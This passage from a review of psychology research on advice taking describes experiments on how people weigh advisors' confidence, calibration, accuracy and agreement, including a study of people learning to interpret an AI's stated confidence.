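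This also complicates the finding that confidence worked as well by instant message as face to face. The message exchanges were very short, and partners seldom discussed how sure they were. Usually, the one with strong evidence suggested an answer first. A quick answer can be a sign of confidence, but the other partner may also accept it because it is the only one suggested.

Partners also had a financial reason to agree, because once one had settled on an answer, the other could earn money only by choosing it too. A student could therefore go along with an answer without believing it was right. A patient or manager who receives advice doesn't usually have this incentive. The pay may have made people more willing to give way than they would be in an ordinary judge-advisor experiment, but it can't explain why the better-informed partner usually prevailed.

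Confidence usually helped the pairs find the right answer. Personality mattered little when people had strong evidence, but when their evidence was weak, students in the third experiment who were more dominant and less open to new ideas and experiences persuaded their partners more often.

### When high confidence seems less expert

A moderately confident advisor is sometimes more persuasive than a highly confident one. Wesson describes a 1971 experiment by London, McSeveney and Tropper in which women read arguments about a legal case that were expressed with high, medium or low confidence. The medium level persuaded them most, and they felt more antagonism toward the speaker as confidence rose. In a study by Pulford (2002), women were again most influenced by a moderately confident speaker, while men didn't change their answers at any level of confidence. The first study used a single case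 and the second only nine questions, so they are weak evidence for a general difference between men and women.

People may also compare an advisor's confidence with the quality of the argument. In a 2002 study by Zarnoth and Sniezek, a highly confident speaker was more persuasive than an unsure one when the argument was strong, but less persuasive when it was weak. High confidence may have made the weak argument look worse by suggesting that the speaker hadn't noticed its flaws.

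The effect of confidence also depends on the advisor's expertise and the type of question. Woo cites a 2025 study by Wang and colleagues in which high confidence increased an advisor's influence more when the advisor had more expertise in the task. Van Swol (2011) found that confident advice was influential both on matters of taste and on questions with a correct answer, but more so on questions with a correct answer. This makes sense if people use confidence as a sign of knowledge, since an advisor who is sure that a film is good may just have different tastes.

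Palmeira and Heath (2025) report the clearest reversal of the usual effect in *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise*. They gave participants the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of problems with tempting but wrong answers. In one well-known problem, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. People who get such problems right have usually checked their first thought.

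Participants with lower scores treated a forecaster's high confidence as a sign of expertise, while those with higher scores tended to see it as a sign of incompetence and judged moderately confident forecasters to be more expert. The pattern appeared when people rated a single forecaster and when they chose between two. Palmeira and Heath's studies covered financial advice, product performance and sports results, all areas where outcomes can be hard to predict. Someone who claims to be 95% sure that a share price will rise next week may seem not to understand how unpredictable share prices are.

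The reversal disappeared when the situation suggested that the outcome was nearly certain. If a chess champion is about to play a beginner, for example, a forecaster who is 95% sure who will win doesn't seem reckless, and one who is only 65% sure seems poorly informed. Reflective people thus seem to compare an advisor's confidence with how predictable they think the outcome is. If they misjudge that, they may reject an expert who has good reason to be sure. Reflection itself may not cause the skepticism, because people who score well on the test may differ in other ways, such as how comfortable they are with numbers.

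Palmeira and Heath also found that when advisors made several predictions, those whose confidence varied more from one prediction to the next seemed more expert. Some advisors could improve their image by lowering their average confidence while varying it more. So Ben, whose confidence varied, could seem more expert than Anna, who was always 90% sure, before anyone had checked their answers.

But variation in confidence alone doesn't prove that an advisor can tell good answers from bad ones. Someone who alternated between 60% and 90% at random would vary as much as Ben, and a judge who never saw the right answers couldn't distinguish that advisor from Ben. Seeming more expert also may not give an advisor more influence over a judge's estimate.

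The same lack of feedback makes it impossible to tell whether people would go on deferring to confident advisors after seeing them make mistakes.

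## Experiments that reveal whether the advisor was right

Researchers can test whether judges rely on the confidence heuristic or on the presumption of calibration by telling them which answers were right. The early tests seemed to conflict. Students choosing a financial advisor preferred an overconfident one, but students reading testimony trusted a confident witness less after one mistake.

### The overconfident financial advisor

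Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, ran three experiments in which college students compared two fictional financial advisors who judged how likely various stocks were to rise. The "moderate" advisor was reasonably well calibrated, and the "extreme" advisor was overconfident. According to Sah and colleagues, the two always agreed on whether a stock would go up or down, but the extreme advisor was 15 percentage points surer, giving a stock an 80% chance of rising, for example, when the moderate advisor gave it 65%. Both were right about 18 of the 24 stocks.

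Students tended to prefer the extreme advisor in all three experiments. Wake Forest University's announcement of the research (2001) reported that two thirds would rather hire the overconfident advisor. The advisors' confidence also affected how knowledgeable they seemed. In the third experiment, it affected how often students thought they had picked the right direction, although the advisors had been right equally often.

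The two advisors were equally accurate, so these results don't show that people value confidence above accuracy. A student who bought every stock an advisor expected to rise would have bought the same stocks with either advisor. Adding 15 points each time also leaves the order of the judgments unchanged, so the extreme advisor's confidence separated good predictions from bad ones about as well as the moderate advisor's. The exaggeration would mainly hurt someone who used the stated probabilities to decide how much money to bet.

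The extreme advisor may also have looked better on most of the stocks. Suppose the moderate advisor is always 75% sure, the extreme advisor is always 90% sure, and both are right on the same 18 of 24 stocks. The extreme advisor comes closer to the truth on those 18 stocks, and the moderate advisor comes closer on the other 6. The moderate advisor has the better Brier score, 0.19 against 0.21, because the score penalizes large errors more heavily. But someone who counted which advisor came closer on each stock would favor the extreme advisor by 18 to 6.

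That kind of counting takes some effort. In the third experiment, students who enjoyed effortful thinking seemed to like the extreme advisor more, which is hard to explain if the preference comes from mental laziness.

### Confident witnesses who make a mistake

Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues (2007), in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility*, found that a mistake hurts a witness's credibility more if the witness was confident about it. Jarrett (2007), in *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error*, describes the first experiment, in which 48 students each read one of four versions of a courtroom transcript about a campus theft. A key witness was either absolutely sure of the testimony or admitted being uncertain. In half the versions, the witness made an error, saying that the thief had left the victim's room an hour and a half earlier than the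 victim said.

Students found the confident witness more credible when the testimony contained no error, and the uncertain witness more credible when it did. An uncertain prosecution witness who made the error was as likely to produce a guilty verdict as a confident one who made none. But only about a dozen students read each version, too few to show that these two witnesses were equally persuasive.

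In the second experiment, 103 participants read conflicting accounts of a car accident from a confident witness and an uncertain one. They found the confident witness more credible until they learned that both witnesses had been wrong about their own activities earlier that day. They then found the uncertain witness more credible. These errors had nothing to do with the accident, so participants were using them to judge how far to trust the witnesses' other statements. In two later experiments with opposing witnesses to a car accident, MacCoun and colleagues found that neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained whom participants believed.

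These findings conflict with Price and Stone's less than they seem to. In both the stock experiments and the second witness experiment, the two sources had equally good records and differed only in confidence. But participants could more easily see that the confidence was unjustified in the witness experiment, where they had only one mistake to remember. Price and Stone's students had to keep track of 24 predictions, most of them right, from two advisors whose confidence differed by only 15 points.

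An experiment with children and adults suggests that the difficulty of comparing an advisor's confidence with their accuracy affects whom people believe. Tenney, Small and colleagues (2011), in *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration*, found that adults used calibration (how well confidence matches accuracy) to judge credibility but 5- and 6-year-olds did not. *You Seem Certain but You Were Wrong Before*, a later paper on preschoolers, describes the task. Two witnesses each made one correct and one incorrect statement. One was confident both times, and the other only when correct. Both then made further statements with confidence. Adults believed the witness whose confidence had varied with accuracy, but children believed the always-confident witness, as did adults distracted by a second mental task.

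The witness whose confidence varied had discrimination, like Ben in the earlier example, and the other had none, like Anna. Adults could recognize the difference after two statements from each witness, but only when they could concentrate.

### Varying confidence and accuracy separately

Sah and colleagues tried to resolve the conflict with a task in which judges made their own estimates and had money at stake. In their first study, 184 people, more than 90% of them students, guessed the weights of ten people from photographs showing only the head and shoulders. For each photograph, participants divided 100% among 14 ten-pound bands between 90 and 230 pounds, according to how likely they thought each was. They then saw an advisor's estimate, such as 65% confidence that the person weighed between 90 and 99 pounds, and could revise their answers. They believed the advisor had better information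 because the advisor had seen a full-body picture.

Participants earned lottery tickets for a chance to win $100. For each photograph, the number of tickets was twice the probability they had put on the right band, minus the square of each probability they had put on a wrong one. Someone who put 80% on the right band and 20% on a wrong one earned 1.56 tickets, while someone who put 20% on the right band and 80% on a wrong one scored −0.24.

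The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four fictional advisors. Two were about 95% sure on average, and the other two about 30%. One advisor at each confidence level was right about all the first five photographs, and the other was wrong about all five, by two to four weight bands. Participants learned the true weight after each of these photographs. For the last five, every advisor named the correct band without saying how sure they were, and participants no longer learned the weight.

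The weight bands let the researchers separate accuracy from confidence, which is difficult in a yes-or-no task. If the question is whether someone weighs more than 150 pounds and the true weight is 152, an advisor who is 100% sure of "yes" is automatically closer to the truth than one who is 51% sure. With weight bands, an advisor can choose the right one while being only 30% sure of it.

After the last photograph, participants rated the advisor on six qualities, including competence, reliability and how much they trusted and liked the advisor. The table shows the average ratings (higher is better) and those from the part of the second study in which participants also saw whether the advisor was right.

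| Advisor | Stated confidence | Rating, first study | Rating, second study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | About 95% | 4.00 | 4.41 |
| Always right | About 30% | 3.67 | 4.27 |
| Always wrong | About 30% | 2.84 | 2.98 |
| Always wrong | About 95% | 2.23 | 2.39 |

In both studies, participants gave their lowest ratings to the confident advisor who was always wrong. Confidence lowered this advisor's ratings, although the heuristic predicts that it should have raised them. Accuracy still mattered far more than confidence. In the first study, participants rated accurate advisors about 1.3 points higher than inaccurate ones.

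Participants were much more forgiving of underconfidence. An advisor with a true 30% chance of being right each time would be right five times in a row only about once in 400 tries, so the unsure advisor who was always right was clearly miscalibrated too. That advisor was rated 0.33 points below the confident advisor in the first study and 0.14 points below in the second, where the gap was not statistically reliable. If people rewarded only a match between confidence and accuracy, they should have penalized the unsure advisor more. A judge can do well by following an advisor who is always right, even an unsure one, but following one who is confidently wrong leads to wrong answers.

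Participants whose advisor had been right also followed the advice more closely. In the last five photographs of the first study, they gave it a weight of 0.84, compared with 0.54 among those whose advisor had been wrong. The advisor's earlier confidence made no reliable difference. By then the advisors had stopped saying how sure they were, which could have hidden an effect, but the result was the same for the first five photographs.

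### When feedback is free, absent or costly

The second study had 377 participants, again mostly students, and used the same four kinds of advisor but only five photographs. It also varied what participants could learn about the advisor's accuracy. After each final estimate, 120 participants learned for free whether the advice was right and, if not, how many bands off it was. Another 131 got no feedback. The remaining 126 could buy this feedback before each photograph for one lottery ticket, when the most they could win on a photograph was two.

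The table shows the average weight of advice in each condition, first by the advisor's confidence and then by accuracy.

| Feedback | Confident advisor | Unsure advisor | Accurate advisor | Inaccurate advisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.53 |
| None | 0.93 | 0.60 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| One ticket | 0.77 | 0.54 | No reliable difference | No reliable difference |

With free feedback, accuracy again had a clear effect on influence, but confidence did not. Without feedback, participants gave confident advisors a weight of 0.93 and unsure ones 0.60. Accuracy made no difference because participants had no way to detect it. They also rated confident advisors more highly (3.54 against 3.20).

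The difference of 0.09 between confident and unsure advisors in the free-feedback condition was not statistically significant, but with only 120 participants, confidence could still have had a modest effect. The results therefore show that a visible record matters much more than confidence, but not that confidence stops mattering.

The weights in the no-feedback condition don't look irrational. If an advisor is 95% sure of a band and the judge believes the advisor, the judge should give the advice a weight close to 0.95. An advisor who is 30% sure also deserves considerable weight, because guessing among 14 bands would be right only 7% of the time and the advisor has seen a better photograph. Participants seem to have taken the confident advisors' statements almost at face value, as both the heuristic and the presumption of calibration predict.

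### Confidence discourages checking

Participants who had to pay for feedback accepted 22% of the offers, and about 44% bought it at least once. Among those with a confident advisor, 35% bought any feedback, and the average was 0.63 purchases out of five offers. Among those with an unsure advisor, 53% bought any, and the average was 1.58. The advisor's actual accuracy had no effect on how often participants bought feedback.

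This makes sense for a judge who presumes that advisors are well calibrated. An advisor who is 95% sure seems to need no checking, while one who is 30% sure seems likely to be wrong. But judges are then least likely to test the presumption when relying on it is riskiest. A participant who put 95% on a confident advisor's wrong band lost about 0.9 tickets per photograph. If the participant's own guesses would at least have broken even, buying feedback on the first photograph would have paid for itself by the third. Participants couldn't know in advance, though, that their advisor would be wrong every time.

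Participants who never bought feedback gave confident advisors a weight of 0.83 and unsure ones 0.42. Those who bought it gave confident and unsure advisors almost the same weight, at 0.67 and 0.68, but gave accurate advisors 0.91 and inaccurate ones 0.50. Buying feedback may have changed how participants used the advice, but those who chose to buy it may already have been more skeptical or more interested in accuracy. This comparison is therefore weaker evidence than the randomized one between free feedback and no feedback.

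Outside the laboratory, checking often takes much more than giving up a lottery ticket. Sah and colleagues point out that the predictions of political candidates and management consultants are often too vague, conditional and long-term to check easily.

### Why ratings and influence diverged

Participants' ratings of their advisors were often a poor predictor of how much the advisors influenced them. The two correlated at 0.44 in the first study and 0.20 in the second, so ratings accounted for only about 19% and 4% of the variation in influence.

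The difference is clearest for confident advisors who were always right. Participants who could see that record rated them 4.41, while those without feedback rated them 3.54. Yet the two groups gave the advice similar weights, 0.84 and 0.89. Participants without feedback were cautious when rating the advisors but not when using their advice.

Sah and colleagues suggest that people may respond to confidence without being aware of it, so that confidence affects their estimates more than it affects their considered opinion of the advisor. The studies didn't measure awareness, however, and the researchers also mention a simpler explanation, that participants had no better information than the advice. Someone who has seen only a person's face may doubt an advisor who has seen the whole person and still do best to follow the advice. Similarly, in the coin-counting experiments described earlier,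 participants with blurred photographs gave advice more weight without trusting it more.

This may also explain why participants still gave a weight above 0.5 to advisors who were always wrong, even when they could see the advisors' mistakes. The second study's average also includes the first photograph, on which participants decided before seeing any feedback.

How the researchers measured influence could also have weakened the correlation. They ignored the direction of each movement, so a participant who moved 10 pounds away from the advice got the same score as one who moved 10 pounds toward it. Averaging six related ratings tends to give a steadier measure than a handful of estimates. Measurement error may therefore explain some of the gap between what participants said and what they did.

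### Whether good evidence excuses a confident error

A confident answer can be right or wrong by luck. In *Speaker trustworthiness*, Pozzi and Mazzarella (2023) tested whether people take this into account in two online experiments with a total of 217 native English speakers. They adapted their materials from MacCoun and colleagues' second experiment.

Participants read statements from two witnesses who disagreed about which car had caused an accident. Both witnesses identified the same man as a passenger in one of the cars, but only one was confident in the identification. Participants rated each witness's credibility from 1 to 6 and chose which statement they believed. They repeated both judgments after learning whether the identification was correct, and again after learning what evidence the witnesses had.

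In the first experiment, the identification was wrong, but the real passenger turned out to have an identical twin who was also friends with the driver. In the second, the identification was right, but security footage showed that the passenger had his back turned the whole time, so neither witness could have seen his face.

| Experiment and stage | Confident witness's credibility | Unsure witness's credibility | Believed confident witness |
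|---|---|---|---|
| 1: before any feedback | 4.38 | 3.79 | 63% |
| 1: identification was wrong | 2.67 | 4.10 | 22% |
| 1: passenger had a twin | 4.07 | 3.94 | 63% |
| 2: before any feedback | 4.42 | 4.03 | 65% |
| 2: identification was right | 4.79 | 4.10 | 74% |
| 2: face was not visible | 3.43 | 3.94 | 49% |

The twin restored the confident witness's credibility to slightly below its starting level. In MacCoun and colleagues' original experiment, with 105 participants, a good excuse had restored it completely. The security footage lowered the confident witness's credibility below that of the unsure one, even though both had been right.

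These judgments make sense if people want to predict how reliable a witness will be in future. A witness misled by an identical twin may be reliable about everything else, but one who is sure about a face he never saw will probably make other unfounded claims. Neither the simple confidence heuristic nor a tally of right and wrong answers can explain this pattern.

Pozzi and Mazzarella conclude that having good evidence matters more for trust than being right. Once participants knew everything, they rated the witness who was wrong for a good reason above the one who was right by luck (4.07 versus 3.43). But they always learned about the evidence last, when it may have had the most effect, and a courtroom setting encourages people to think about evidence. Outside the laboratory, people who receive advice seldom get a clear explanation of why an advisor was wrong, and an advisor who offers one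 may be making excuses.

The unsure witness's credibility hardly changed in the second experiment, even though he too had identified a man whose face he couldn't see. As in the weight-guessing studies, people were lenient with a speaker who had claimed little certainty.

### Confidence in an advisor's manner

In most of these experiments, participants read how confident the advisor or witness was. The partner-choice experiments described earlier found that a confident manner can remain an advantage after a poor result if nobody can tie the confidence to a specific claim. In the last experiment of that series, Tenney and colleagues had 302 students play managers and watch short videos of two employees advising them. Each employee recommended two business decisions, such as adding a client. One seemed sure about both, and the other seemed sure about one and hesitant about the other. Participants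 then learned that each employee had been right once and wrong once.

One group of participants watched the videos with sound and also read how confident each advisor said he was. A second group only watched the videos with sound. A third group watched them without sound, so they could see whether an advisor looked confident but couldn't connect that confidence to either decision.

| Version | Thought the confident advisor better: before results | After results | Believed him about another decision |
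|---|---|---|---|
| Sound and written confidence | 71% | 42% | 32% |
| Sound only | 83% | 45% | 38% |
| Silent | 73% | 56% | 57% |

Even without a written statement, participants judged the advisor less favorably for a firm voice when they could hear which decision it referred to. The clearest difference was in whom they would believe about another decision, which is closer to advice taking than a general opinion of who is better at the job.

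A confident manner protected the advisor less here than it had protected potential partners. In the silent version, his lead shrank from 73% to 56%, and participants ended up rating the two advisors almost equally competent, at 3.50 and 3.53 out of 6. People may pay more attention to mistakes when evaluating an advisor than when choosing a teammate.

### How much a short record can reveal

Most participants in these experiments were students, but that probably doesn't explain why confident errors backfire. Pozzi and Mazzarella's participants were 37 years old on average and also turned against a confident witness who made an unexplained mistake. The larger problem is that the experiments made errors unusually easy to notice. A person reading a brief story about two witnesses has little else to think about and learns of the mistake minutes after reading the confident claim. A manager may not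 learn that a forecast was wrong until months later, and by then may not remember how sure the forecaster was.

The weight-guessing studies were more realistic in giving participants a reason to care about accuracy, but each advisor was either always right or always wrong. An advisor who is really right 95% of the time would miss five answers in a row about three times in ten million, so participants needed only a few photographs to see that a confident advisor who kept missing was badly overconfident. Participants also couldn't learn whether an advisor was surer of right answers than of wrong ones, because no advisor gave both.

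Ordinary overconfidence is much harder to detect. Anna, who says she is 90% sure but is right 70% of the time, will get at least four of five answers right about 53% of the time, compared with about 92% for a perfectly calibrated advisor who says 90%. So after five answers, a judge will often have seen nothing to suggest that Anna is overconfident.

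## Experiments over many trials on learning an advisor's calibration

Anna's overconfidence should become easy to notice over a longer record. After 54 answers at "90% sure", she would have about 38 right, while an advisor who was right 90% of the time would have about 49. A judge who still defers to her either has not learned that she is overconfident or has learned it and failed to use it. More experience, or a summary of her record, could solve the first problem but not necessarily the second.

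### Seven advisors and a benchmark

In Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026), *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, 89 people took part in two experiments designed to separate these problems. On each trial, participants watched a cloud of dots for half a second. Some of the dots moved in the same direction, and participants drew a line to estimate that direction. They also stated, from 0% to 100%, how likely their line was to be within 10 degrees of the true direction. They then saw an advisor's line and confidence next to their own, drew a final line and learned the true direction. Both their first and final answers affected their pay.

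Each participant worked with seven advisors for 54 trials each. Participants knew that the advisors were artificial, so their beliefs about machines may have affected the results. The researchers modeled each advisor on the participant's own earlier performance and changed at most one property:

| Advisor | Difference from the participant |
|---|---|
| More accurate | Accuracy 20 percentage points higher |
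| Less accurate | Accuracy 20 points lower |
| More confident | Average confidence 20 points higher |
| Less confident | Average confidence 20 points lower |
| High discrimination | Confidence correlated with being right at about 0.7 |
| No discrimination | Confidence unrelated to being right |
| Copy | None |

A correlation of 0.7 is very high. It would be about 0.33 for Ben in the earlier example, and the correlation between the participants' own confidence and their accuracy was only about 0.23.

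To work out how well participants could have done, the researchers built a Bayesian model that finds the best final answer from the information available at each point. At the start of a block in the first experiment, the model treats every level of accuracy, average confidence and discrimination as equally likely for the new advisor. On each trial, it calculates how probable the two lines and two confidence ratings would be for every direction in which the dots might have moved, based on the earlier trials with the participant and the advisor. It then uses these probabilities to estimate the true direction, which is the best final answer.

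The model then receives the true direction, as the participant does, and uses it to update its estimates for the next trial. If the advisor was 90% sure but missed by 60 degrees, for example, the model lowers its estimate of the advisor's accuracy and assigns a higher probability to the advisor being generally overconfident or unable to tell good answers from bad ones.

A simplified case shows how this determines the weight of advice. Suppose the participant's line points to 10 degrees and the advisor's to 40. If their errors are independent and usually about the same size, the best answer is the midpoint, 25 degrees. If the participant's errors are typically twice as large and both sets of errors follow a bell curve, the advice should get four times as much weight as the participant's own answer. The weight of advice is then 0.8, and the best answer is 34 degrees. Confidence matters because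 it can show whether an error is likely to be smaller or larger than usual on a given trial.

### What participants gained and what they missed

In the first experiment, 46 participants could learn about the advisors only from the feedback. Advice raised their average accuracy from 42% to 51%, and no advisor made them less accurate. When advisors were about as accurate as the participants, the participants' final answers were more accurate than both their own first answers and the advice, as one would expect from combining independent estimates.

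The model outperformed participants most with the best advisors. The more accurate advisor raised participants' accuracy by 16 points, but the model was another 12 points more accurate. With the high-discrimination advisor, participants gained 11 points and fell 8 short of the model. They fell 4 points short with the copy and with the less confident advisor, and showed no reliable shortfall with the other three. Participants who had the more accurate advisor would have done 6 points better by copying all of the advisor's answers.

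One reason is that participants gave advice an average weight of only 0.36. The advisors were about as accurate as the participants overall, so a weight of about 0.5 would have been appropriate, but even the more accurate advisor got less than that. At the end of each block, participants estimated their own accuracy at 55% and the advisors' at 56% on average, so a belief that the advisors were less accurate doesn't explain the discounting. Both estimates were about 10 points too high.

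Participants also used the right information but gave it the wrong relative weights. The table shows roughly how much more weight participants and the model each gave to an advisor who was 20 points more accurate or more confident than the participant. The figures are calculated from the study's regression estimates.

| Advisor's 20-point advantage | Added weight from participants | Added weight from the model |
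|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| Average confidence | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Confidence on this trial, relative to each party's average | 0.10 | 0.14 |

Participants gave an advisor about as much credit for being generally more confident as for being more accurate, even though the confident advisor was no more accurate than the participants themselves. They gave too little weight to the advisor's confidence on each trial, which was usually the more informative signal.

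To use this signal well, a judge has to rescale the advisor's confidence by comparing each statement with the advisor's usual level. Suppose two advisors are each right half the time, but one is 80% sure on average and the other 40%. An answer given with 60% confidence is probably less reliable than usual if it comes from the first advisor, and more reliable than usual if it comes from the second. Participants did rescale, but only about 40% as much as the model did.

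They were also much better at using their own confidence than the advisor's. When their own confidence changed, they adjusted the weight they gave the advice almost as much as the model did. When the advisor's confidence changed, the gap between their adjustment and the model's was more than seven times as large. In particular, they gave too little weight to advice from an unusually confident advisor. They paid more attention to confidence when it was a better guide to accuracy, but they made only about a third of the adjustment the model did.

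### When participants knew the record in advance

Perhaps participants misused the advice because they hadn't worked out what the advisors were like. To test this, Zonca and colleagues ran a second experiment with 43 new participants. Before each block, a screen showed the accuracy and average confidence of both the participant and the advisor. It also showed how confident each tended to be when right and when wrong, as a graph and as two averages. The researchers explained how to read the graph but not how to use it to weigh advice. Participants still got feedback after each trial.

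The screen did help participants understand the advisors. After the first experiment, they recognized which advisors were more accurate and estimated average confidence reasonably well, but their estimates of discrimination didn't reliably distinguish the advisor with a correlation of 0.7 from the one with a correlation of zero. In the second experiment, participants could tell the advisors apart on all three properties.

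However, participants used the advice only slightly better. Accuracy rose from 43% to 53%, and the average weight of advice was 0.35. Participants still gave too little weight to the advice in general and to the advisor's accuracy, and too much to average confidence. They also rescaled too little and neglected the advisor's confidence on the current trial. With the more accurate advisor, they remained 10 points below the model, although the screen had shown that this advisor was right much more often than they were.

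Zonca and colleagues also compared how closely the weights matched the model's in the two experiments, using a scale on which 1 is a perfect match. The difference was 0.01 and not statistically reliable (95% confidence interval −0.02 to 0.05), so any overall benefit of the screen was probably small. The one clear improvement was in how participants used trial-to-trial differences in confidence. This may have helped with the high-discrimination advisor, who raised accuracy by 15 points in the second experiment and 11 in the first.

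This comparison left out the first third of each block in the first experiment, when participants were still getting to know the advisor. It therefore shows only that a summary adds little to about 18 trials of experience. A summary could help much more early on, when people have no other information about the advisor.

### How much slow learning explains

Slow learning is a poor explanation for most of these errors. In the first experiment, participants' use of advice had largely settled by the end of the first third of each block. They may have settled on a wrong impression, since their estimates of the more accurate and less accurate advisors were only about 16 points apart, when the true difference was about 40. But participants in the second experiment received the correct figures and still made the same errors.

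Zonca and colleagues attribute the errors to two problems. People favor their own judgments by default, and they find it hard to turn general knowledge about an advisor into the right adjustment on a particular trial. The second problem may partly reflect the difficulty of the task. The model can combine two estimates, two confidence ratings and six personal characteristics on every trial, and the researchers acknowledge that it ignores mental effort, so falling short of it isn't necessarily unreasonable. But some mistakes could be avoided without complicated calculation, such as giving a weight below 0.5 to an advisor known to be 20 points more accurate.

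*Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested whether people can learn to interpret an AI's confidence when they have no answer of their own. On each of 50 trials, the 200 online participants saw the AI's answer about which color of dot was most common, along with its stated confidence. They then judged whether the AI was right and received feedback. The display contained equal numbers of each color, so participants could succeed only by learning what the AI's confidence meant.

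The AI was right half the time in all four versions, which differed in how its confidence related to its accuracy. In the standard version, an answer was probably right if the AI was more than 50% sure. That threshold was about 75% for the overconfident AI and about 25% for the underconfident AI. In the reversed version, the AI was more likely to be right when it was less sure. The table shows how often participants judged the AI correctly.

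| AI's confidence | First 10 trials | Last 10 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People thus corrected for overconfidence and underconfidence within 50 trials. Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a formula:

log-odds of the AI being right, as the participant sees it = b + w × log-odds of the AI's stated confidence

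The log-odds of a probability is the logarithm of the ratio of the chance that something is true to the chance that it is false, so it is 0 at 50%. In the formula, b is the participant's general trust in the AI, and w is how strongly the participant responds to its confidence. If b is 0 and w is 1, the participant takes the AI's stated confidence at face value. The researchers estimated that participants typically started with b at 0.60 and w at 0.69. They would have expected the AI to be right about 65% of the time when it said 50%, and about 89% when it said 90%. After each trial, b and w change in proportion to how wrong the participant's expectation was. With an overconfident AI, for example, b should fall.

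Reversed confidence was much harder to learn. In that version, 44% of participants were still right at most 60% of the time over the last 20 trials, compared with less than 15% in each of the other versions. Most of those who failed had come to treat confidence as almost meaningless, but hadn't discovered that higher confidence meant lower accuracy.

In the other three versions, the AI's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones unusually well. Someone using the best cutoff could have told them apart 97% of the time, and few human advisors are so easy to read. Zonca and colleagues' participants couldn't describe the difference between advisors with correlations of 0.7 and 0 after 54 trials with each, so judges would probably find it even harder to say how Ben differs from Anna.

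People therefore seem to learn slowly about an advisor's discrimination, at least when they have to put what they have learned into words. They can learn about an advisor's accuracy or general overconfidence in a few dozen trials with immediate feedback. The larger problem is combining what they have learned with their own opinion.

### Learning from agreement

Without feedback, a judge can still observe how often an advisor agrees with them. If both are right more often than not and their errors are independent, agreement is a sign of accuracy. In a choice between two options, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

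chance of agreement = (a × b) + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

Here a is the judge's accuracy and b is the advisor's. A judge who is right 70% of the time agrees with an 80%-accurate advisor on 62% of questions and with a 60%-accurate advisor on 54%. The better advisor agrees more often, but a judge who took the agreement rate as the advisor's accuracy would underestimate both.

Pescetelli and Yeung (2020) propose in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* that people improve on this by taking their own confidence into account. If a judge is 95% sure and the advisor disagrees, the advisor has only a 5% chance of being right, so the disagreement is strong evidence against the advisor. If the judge is 55% sure, the advisor has a 45% chance of being right, so the disagreement is weak evidence. By adding up such cases, a judge can learn about an advisor without ever seeing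 a correct answer, but only if the judge's own confidence is a reasonable guide to accuracy.

In the first experiment, 46 people judged which of two briefly shown boxes contained more dots. They then heard one of four advisors say either "I'm sure" or "I think" before naming a box. Two advisors were right 80% of the time and two 60%. At each level of accuracy, one advisor was always right when sure, while the other's confidence was unrelated to whether the advice was right. All four said "I'm sure" equally often, so participants couldn't prefer an advisor just for sounding confident more often.

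Half the participants received feedback after each trial. Across both groups, participants rated the more accurate advisors and those with informative confidence as more competent, and were more influenced by them. Feedback made no reliable difference to these effects, although with 23 people in each group the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. In the group without feedback, the effects on influence were statistically reliable, while those on competence ratings were borderline. Participants met each advisor 100 times, and the researchers found no notable changes over the experiment, which is another reason to doubt that people mainly need more trials.

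### How agreement rewards shared errors

Agreement is misleading when the judge and advisor make the same mistakes. Suppose a judge answers 100 two-option questions and gets 70 right. One advisor, Carla, reads the same newspaper as the judge and has picked up many of the same false beliefs. Another advisor, Dan, gets his information elsewhere.

| Advisor | Agrees when the judge is right (70 questions) | Agrees when the judge is wrong (30 questions) | Total agreements | Advisor's right answers |
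|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carla | 55 | 25 | 80 | 60 |
| Dan | 55 | 5 | 60 | 80 |

Carla and Dan agree with the judge equally often when the judge is right. Carla agrees more often overall only because she endorses more of the judge's mistakes, while Dan could have corrected most of them. A judge who never sees the correct answers and counts agreements will trust Carla more.

Weighting agreement by confidence helps, but not enough. If the judge is 80% sure on average when right and 60% sure when wrong, this method estimates Carla's accuracy at 64% and Dan's at 60%. Carla still comes out ahead, though by 4 points instead of 20. If the newspaper has made the judge 80% sure of the false beliefs too, the estimates are 68% for Carla and 56% for Dan.

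Pescetelli and Yeung's second experiment, with 46 participants, included advisors with the same proportions of agreement and accuracy as Carla and Dan. Without feedback, participants rated advisors who agreed with them more often as more competent, but their ratings didn't reliably distinguish accurate advisors from inaccurate ones. Accuracy had some effect on how much the advisors influenced them, as the confidence-weighted account predicts, but agreement had a larger effect. With feedback, accuracy mattered more, but participants still gave advisors some extra credit for agreeing, even though they could see that agreement didn't make an advisor more accurate.

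A third experiment tested whether people use their own confidence in this way. Three advisors were equally accurate and agreed with participants equally often overall. The first was more likely to support participants' correct answers when they were sure of them, the second when they were unsure, and the third was equally likely to do so either way. The results only partly support the account. Without feedback, the first advisor had the most influence, as predicted, but its lead was reliable only over the third advisor, whereas the account predicts the biggest difference between the first and second.

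When participants received feedback, they rated the advisor who supported them when they were unsure above the one who did so when they were sure. That makes sense, because reassurance is more useful to someone in doubt.

Pescetelli and Yeung also used computer simulations to study larger groups. They simulated two groups of people with opposite biases, who used confidence-weighted agreement to learn whom to trust. When feedback was scarce and people sought out those they trusted, they mostly consulted others with the same bias, and both groups' biases persisted. The biases faded when feedback was common or people consulted others at random.

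### Choosing whom to ask

The simulations assume that people seek advice from those who agree with them. Jaquiery and Yeung (2024), in *Preferences for advisor agreement and accuracy*, tested this in nine experiments with 360 participants. Participants first answered questions with help from two advisors in turn, then chose which one to consult on each new question. Some experiments used the dots task and others asked about the dates of historical events. The table shows how often participants chose the first advisor in each pair. An asterisk marks figures that don't differ reliably from 50% (no overall preference).

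| Pair of advisors | Dots, no feedback | Dates, no feedback | Dates, feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| More accurate or less accurate | 57% | 45%* | 67% |
| More agreeable or less agreeable | 61% | 63% | 52%* |
| Accurate or agreeable | 54%* | 49%* | 83% |

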